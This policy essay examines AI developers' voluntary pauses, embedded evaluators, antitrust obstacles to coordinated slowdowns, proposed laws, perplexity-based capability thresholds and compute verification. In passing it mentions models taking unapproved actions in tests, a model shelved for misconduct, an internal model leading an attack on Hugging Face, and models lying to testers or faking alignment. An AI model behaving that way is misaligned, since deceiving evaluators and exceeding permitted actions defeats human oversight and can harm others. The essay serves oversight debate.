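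According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause under the new policy if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei's own description of the race suggests that Anthropic will rarely have such a lead. In June the company offered to pause if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches had called this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because some competitor would always refuse.

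In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but non-binding. It has met at least one of them early. In February it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build a system that could match all the participants in its public reward scheme combined at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026. The page keeps the goal's original wording, so readers can check whether the company has made it easier. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and missing the goal would not have obliged it to stop anything.

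The loosening had begun before February. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, says that version 2.0 replaced some numerical limits with less precise ones in October 2024. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, then cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and to 1.7 a year later. According to the newsletter, the low grades did not hold back the company's valuation. Investors may not have known about the grades, or may have thought that looser rules made the company worth more.

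Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than Rodriguez's paraphrase, which describes the exception as permission to cut corners when someone else does. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, and it would make that decision while a rival was taking its customers.

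Suppose four developers each promise to keep a costly safeguard until a competitor drops it. If one drops it, the other three can do the same without breaking their promises. The safeguard protects the public only as long as the least careful of the four wants to keep it. An unconditional promise by any one of them would at least keep the safeguard on that company's models.

Both companies have since been more cautious than these clauses allow. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes Altman's statement in August that the field needs shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic postponed pretraining. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as ruling out such slowing unless the whole industry joined in, so the decision went somewhat further than he expected. But he adds that developers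 are sometimes forced to act by pressures outsiders can't see. Rivals and customers can't plan around a company's restraint unless it has promised to continue.

The people who apply the rules also matter. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed models for catastrophic risks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each area of risk reported to its head of safety. Outsiders could not easily settle even this fairly simple question about staffing.

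### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Soon after the August pause, OpenAI had to apply its rules to Astra. Two days before the release, the company said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in hacking ability. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The pause had therefore led to tighter security and a restricted product, but not to agreement that the model was aligned.

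OpenAI described Astra as the world's most intelligent and aligned model, although its testers reportedly could not tell whether it was safe. Rodriguez, who reports this, does not name the testers or quote their report, so exactly what they concluded is unclear. They might have meant that they could not rule out catastrophic behaviour, which would be true of any frontier model, or that their tests of this model had largely failed. The second would be a much stronger reason to delay the model.

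An inconclusive safety test is different from a finding of danger. Tests can reveal danger more easily than they can establish safety. The AI Security Institute caught Mythos 5 and other models taking unapproved actions in only 122 runs. A developer that releases models unless testers find something serious will therefore release many that a developer waiting for proof of safety would hold back. OpenAI acted much more like the first kind of developer in Astra's case, although it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found misconduct.

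### What the delays cost

None of these companies has published an estimate of the revenue it lost by waiting, though they describe the cost as significant, real, substantial or painful. Both Anthropic and OpenAI remained among the leading developers after delays of between two weeks and four months, which counts against the idea that any unilateral delay would ruin a company. It is much weaker evidence about a delay of the year or two that Amodei thinks alignment needs, and weaker still about the many years that Lifland thinks it needs, because a company that loses few customers in six weeks might lose most of them in a year.

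The delays also overlapped. RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, notes that safety problems had slowed OpenAI that autumn by about as much as Anthropic was now slowing itself. If two rivals each lose six weeks, the gap between them stays the same, so neither learns what it would have lost by stopping while the other continued. Google is a better comparison, since it released Gemini 4 Neon in November and says the model ranks first on an index of coding agents. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month. But if customers had moved to either company, the reason could have been a better product or a lower price.

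Companies also tend to choose delays they can afford. Suppose a developer considers ten delays, six that would each cost 1% of its annual revenue and four that would each cost 20%. If it makes only the six cheap ones, an outsider who studies them will conclude that delays cost 1%, although the average for all ten is 8.6%. Anthropic could afford a six-week delay around the time of the largest share offering on record. A smaller company in second or third place might not have survived the same decision, or might have gained more from the publicity.

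Companies' own descriptions of what they gave up may be wrong in either direction. A developer that wants credit for a sacrifice has a reason to exaggerate it, and one that wants its rivals to follow has a reason to play it down. Amodei wants both. He calls six weeks very substantial when he describes Anthropic's commitment, and he also hopes the example will persuade others to slow down.

Many delays never become public. A laboratory may hold back a model for a month because the model lies to testers, and tell nobody. Another may consider a pause but secretly reject it because a rival is about to launch. Rejected pauses would reveal the most about how competition affects safety, but companies have strong reasons to keep them private. Finding out how often they happen would require records of what executives considered and turned down, which customers will never see, though an embedded evaluator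 might.

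## Rules and agreements that would apply to every developer

When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it didn't know whether its rivals were taking similar care. Its leaders say they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing this, which is one reason OpenAI wants shared standards. A common rule could make rivals wait too, so that a cautious developer falls less far behind. It could also let buyers see which developers are careful, or reduce what a developer gains by going ahead while others hold back. But almost every proposal depends on someone being able to check what happens inside the companies.

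### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman had pledged to do the same. By mid-October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic's staff could talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

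Anthropic says an evaluator needs independence, deep access, freedom to publish and expertise, including the ability to notice when a test has failed because the model was pretending to be aligned. Independence is harder to arrange, because the companies choose their own evaluators. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic now says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the material on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has less access than METR and needs Anthropic's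 approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. How much the number matters depends on what they are looking for. If they could examine a random 15% of a company's training runs, they would have a 15% chance of catching a single forbidden run and an 80% chance of catching at least one of ten. Six people might therefore expose a company that routinely broke a rule but miss a single, more serious violation.

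Embedded evaluators mainly change what outsiders can observe. A bank that can't test an agent for rare misconduct could read an independent account of how the developer trains and monitors the agent. Rivals that had agreed on a pace could learn whether everyone was keeping to it. But while admitting evaluators is voluntary, a careful developer that exposes its faults may look worse to buyers than a careless one that hides them. A law requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators, as Amodei proposes, would remove that disadvantage.

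### Why competitors cannot simply agree to wait

If Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other to delay their next models by six months, neither would lose customers to the other during the delay. Coordinated pacing is meant to have this effect, but cartels work the same way, since customers are left with older products and can't get newer ones by switching. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, restricts agreements of this kind. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that opponents could describe a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exceptions for joint research give only partial protection. Companies can still slow down separately or obey a government rule.

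Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says developers have hurt their case by talking about slowing down, because antitrust economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its motive. He says developers could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated later releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, so the law already protects such agreements.

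Roger Alford, another former official of the division, warns that companies might also agree to hold safety down. In a similar case, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had cooperated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A pact that set a minimum level of safety and let developers exceed it would therefore probably be easier to defend than one that fixed one level for everybody.

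*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called this "moat-digging" and suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He alluded to a 2014 government statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks, but that statement doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate their pace or release dates. Warning each other about a dangerous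 training method would therefore probably carry much less legal risk than agreeing on when to train.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether an agreement to slow new capabilities needs special protection. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow AI. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. US antitrust law currently makes it financially riskier for developers to agree to slow down, because consumers who win such a case can recover three times their loss. If a delay cost ten million subscribers $5 each, the companies would owe $150 million.

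### The White House accord

On 29 September, six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It asks each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and to make sure they don't break into other systems. It also asks for an internal team to check that this monitoring works, and for an independent external auditor or evaluator to check it again. Both report to an independent committee of the board.

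*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. One company could hire a firm to review its documents for a week, another could give METR desk space for a year, and both could claim to have complied. The reports go to the company's own board, so buyers may never see them. None of the accord's measures obliges anyone to slow down, so a cautious signatory has no assurance that the other five will wait for it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

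The most useful part may be the signatories' promise to meet regularly and develop common standards, which could later become law. Competitors probably also face less antitrust risk if they discuss safety standards in a government-created forum than if they meet privately, although a voluntary document can't change the Sherman Act.

### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei thinks self-regulation is inadequate because a single company that refuses to cooperate could endanger the public. He wants legislation that applies only to frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five parts of his proposal.

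| Principle | What a frontier developer would have to do | Main effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally; disclose serious incidents | Buyers learn about more failures |
| Testing and auditing | Let agencies or licensed firms test its models, and obey an order to stop | Rivals gain nothing by skipping tests |
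| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access of an employee | Breaches are harder to hide |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work | Rushing a new model into research gains less |
| Pacing | Stop at set capability thresholds until safety has improved correspondingly | Waiting costs less, because rivals wait too |

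The first three principles would apply even to models that are not for sale. By contrast, Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI models to new drugs and would let laboratories develop them freely but require thorough testing before release. Approval required only for release would not have covered the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human intervention or understanding. Suppose a laboratory needs 120 days to develop its next model with its current tools, and a new model would double the speed of this research. If the laboratory uses the new model at once, it finishes in 60 days. If it must wait 90 days, it does three quarters of the work at the old speed and the rest in 15 days, finishing in 105 days, which is 45 days later. If the new model made research ten times as fast,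 the laboratory would finish in 12 days without the wait and 93 with it, a difference of 81 days. The rule therefore slows developers most when AI is accelerating research most, and hardly at all when a new model helps little.

For the same reason, the temptation to cheat grows as models improve. The rule also has to define "significantly greater capabilities". If that meant 10% better than the previous model, a developer could make three successive improvements of 9%, for a total of about 30%, without ever waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had served its waiting period.

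Lifland and his colleagues support the first three principles and like the waiting period, but want a longer one. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI also finds it too short. He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically from where it is today. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially, but how far that addresses the criticism would depend on how willing the agency was to use this power.

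His fifth principle leaves even more to the agency, which would set the capability thresholds. Amodei suggests no values for them. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, think regulation of this kind will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in future. Companies might then continue just as dangerously, but with government approval. Buyers would be worse off in one respect, because they might trust an approved model more than an unexamined one.

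### State laws and the federal minimum

Some states have already passed laws on AI development. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register from November. Disclosure laws like California's help buyers and the public see what developers do, but they don't require developers to delay their work.

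Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would let federal law override state law on frontier AI only in the narrowest areas that federal law already covers.

Anthropic's lobbying has favoured weaker regulation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported is an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. A regulator who suspected a model of deceiving its developer might then have had to wait until the danger was immediate before blocking it.

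### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI's November proposal would also stop developers at capability thresholds, but it relies on standards the developers agree on and gives government no specific role. This is a change of emphasis from the blueprint for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Fatima Faisal Khan, 2026) examines that blueprint provision by provision.

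The threshold would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability p to every token, or piece of text, that might come next. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the tokens that appear, and its perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. If a model gave the three tokens that appeared probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3, or 0.77, and its perplexity about 2.2. A model that gave every token that appeared a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

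In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the company's own scores, which it measured on its internal code. The middle column of the table assumes natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
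| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities that he cannot predict |

One condition he suggests for crossing a first limit is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't specify who would verify that developers had met the condition.

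Pachocki has two other reservations about perplexity, besides the difficulty of comparing laboratories' scores and the gains it misses from later training and step-by-step reasoning. It doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. If the lowest score were 0.6, an improvement from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.5, the same improvement would remove only a third. Small improvements near the lowest score could therefore bring large jumps in ability.

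Perplexity misses some capability gains, which is a serious problem for a limit based on it. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, while the larger GPT-4.5 scored better than both. A limit set between these scores would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the later, more capable GPT-5.2. He still considers the measure useful, and pretraining has been improving quickly again.

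A limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look worse at prediction. They could do this without making them less capable, because log-perplexity is an average per token. A model whose total uncertainty about a document is 800 scores 0.8 if its software divides the text into 1,000 tokens, but a worse 1.0 if the software uses 800 longer tokens. Evaluators could avoid this by averaging over characters and choosing the test text themselves, but they would need access to the actual model and some assurance that the company had no better one elsewhere.

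A shared threshold would put cautious developers at less of a competitive disadvantage, since their rivals would stop at the same point. Antitrust lawyers worry about this kind of agreement when it is among companies alone, but Amodei's law would require all of them to stop without one. Altman hopes to discuss perplexity in the meetings that follow the White House accord, and Amodei has called it a step towards a common measure of capability.

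### Counting missiles and counting chips

Some arms control agreements have set limits that each side could verify. In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an agreement that froze how many intercontinental missile launchers the United States and the Soviet Union had. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, because a missile silo is large, takes months to build and stays where it is. Both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. The satellites couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried, so SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, used a counting rule. If a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher for that type counted as holding a missile with several warheads.

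A large data centre is about as visible from space as a missile silo, and its power lines and cooling equipment give some idea of how much computing it can do. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running alignment experiments. A developer can also divide its research among several sites or rent chips in another country. The finished model is a set of files, which someone could copy without moving anything visible to a satellite.

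Regulators could imitate SALT II and count every large data centre as if it did nothing but train frontier models. A cap on the total would be fairly easy to check, but it would also restrict the computing available to customers. The AI Futures Project prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research, which would not restrict customers but would require inspectors to see what the chips are doing. Research can be hard to distinguish from customer use, because in reinforcement learning a model generates enormous amounts of text to practise on, and much of this looks like ordinary service to customers unless inspectors know what happens to the text afterwards.

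A count of chips gives an upper limit on the size of a training run. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they can complete about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A hidden cluster of 10,000 such chips would need 900 days for the same run, so inspectors who had found all the larger clusters could be confident that nobody would finish it sooner. But if better algorithms reduced the computing required by a factor of ten, the hidden cluster would need only 90 days. The cap would then have to fall, and inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters. They would also need to know about the algorithms, which companies guard closely. Even then, counting chips would not show whether the resulting model is aligned.

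This is why embedded evaluators matter to nearly all the other measures. They can read training schedules, ask staff what a run was for and see which model the researchers used. They also have to be everywhere frontier development might happen, including in countries that have not agreed to admit them.

### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could help each government learn of dangers the other has already met. It might also persuade both that a race is more dangerous than they had thought, and that belief matters greatly in the race models. But the channel relies on each country to report its own failures and doesn't limit what either may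 build.

China already suspects that Americans who call for a slowdown want to hold China back, and the US has tightened restrictions on Chinese access to computing power since Amodei's first essay. Diario TI reports that new American rules on remote access to chips led Nvidia to suspend shipments to South-East Asia. The restrictions may preserve the lead that makes it possible for the US to slow down, but they also give China less reason to admit inspectors.

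An agreement on pace would need inspectors fairly soon. According to WPXI, Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers stopped while China secretly continued, and inspectors took eight months to notice, a six-month lead would already have disappeared.

### Who would gain from the rules

Clubic reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and their request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request a ruse, and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. How Washington has made its rules adds to the suspicion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the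 leading AI companies met officials at the White House in August to discuss regulation, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the resulting rulebook was private.

The economic version of the charge is that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small developers. Reason's *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move* (2025) argues that Google or Microsoft could absorb the cost of complying with 50 sets of state rules, while small laboratories and university teams would struggle. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earned $50 million.

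Amodei replies that his law would apply only to frontier companies. That protects most start-ups, but not a small company about to reach the frontier, which would face the whole cost just as it began to threaten the leaders. Government could reduce the problem by paying for the tests or charging developers in proportion to their revenue. Amodei's support for liability and stronger state laws also counts against the accusation, since a company that wanted regulation mainly as protection would presumably prefer immunity and one federal rulebook. OpenAI says it wants a competitive industry in which many companies can succeed, and it published its perplexity scores even though they show competitors where it stands.

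Other critics fear that the companies will get rules too weak to stop them. Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doesn't expect them to be enough for superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. The ban would remove the commercial reward for openly building such AI, but enforcing it would require the same access to laboratories and data centres as enforcing a milder law.

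Amodei says he will make passing his five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock doubts this because of the October draft, and predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. As a test, he proposes writing the federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
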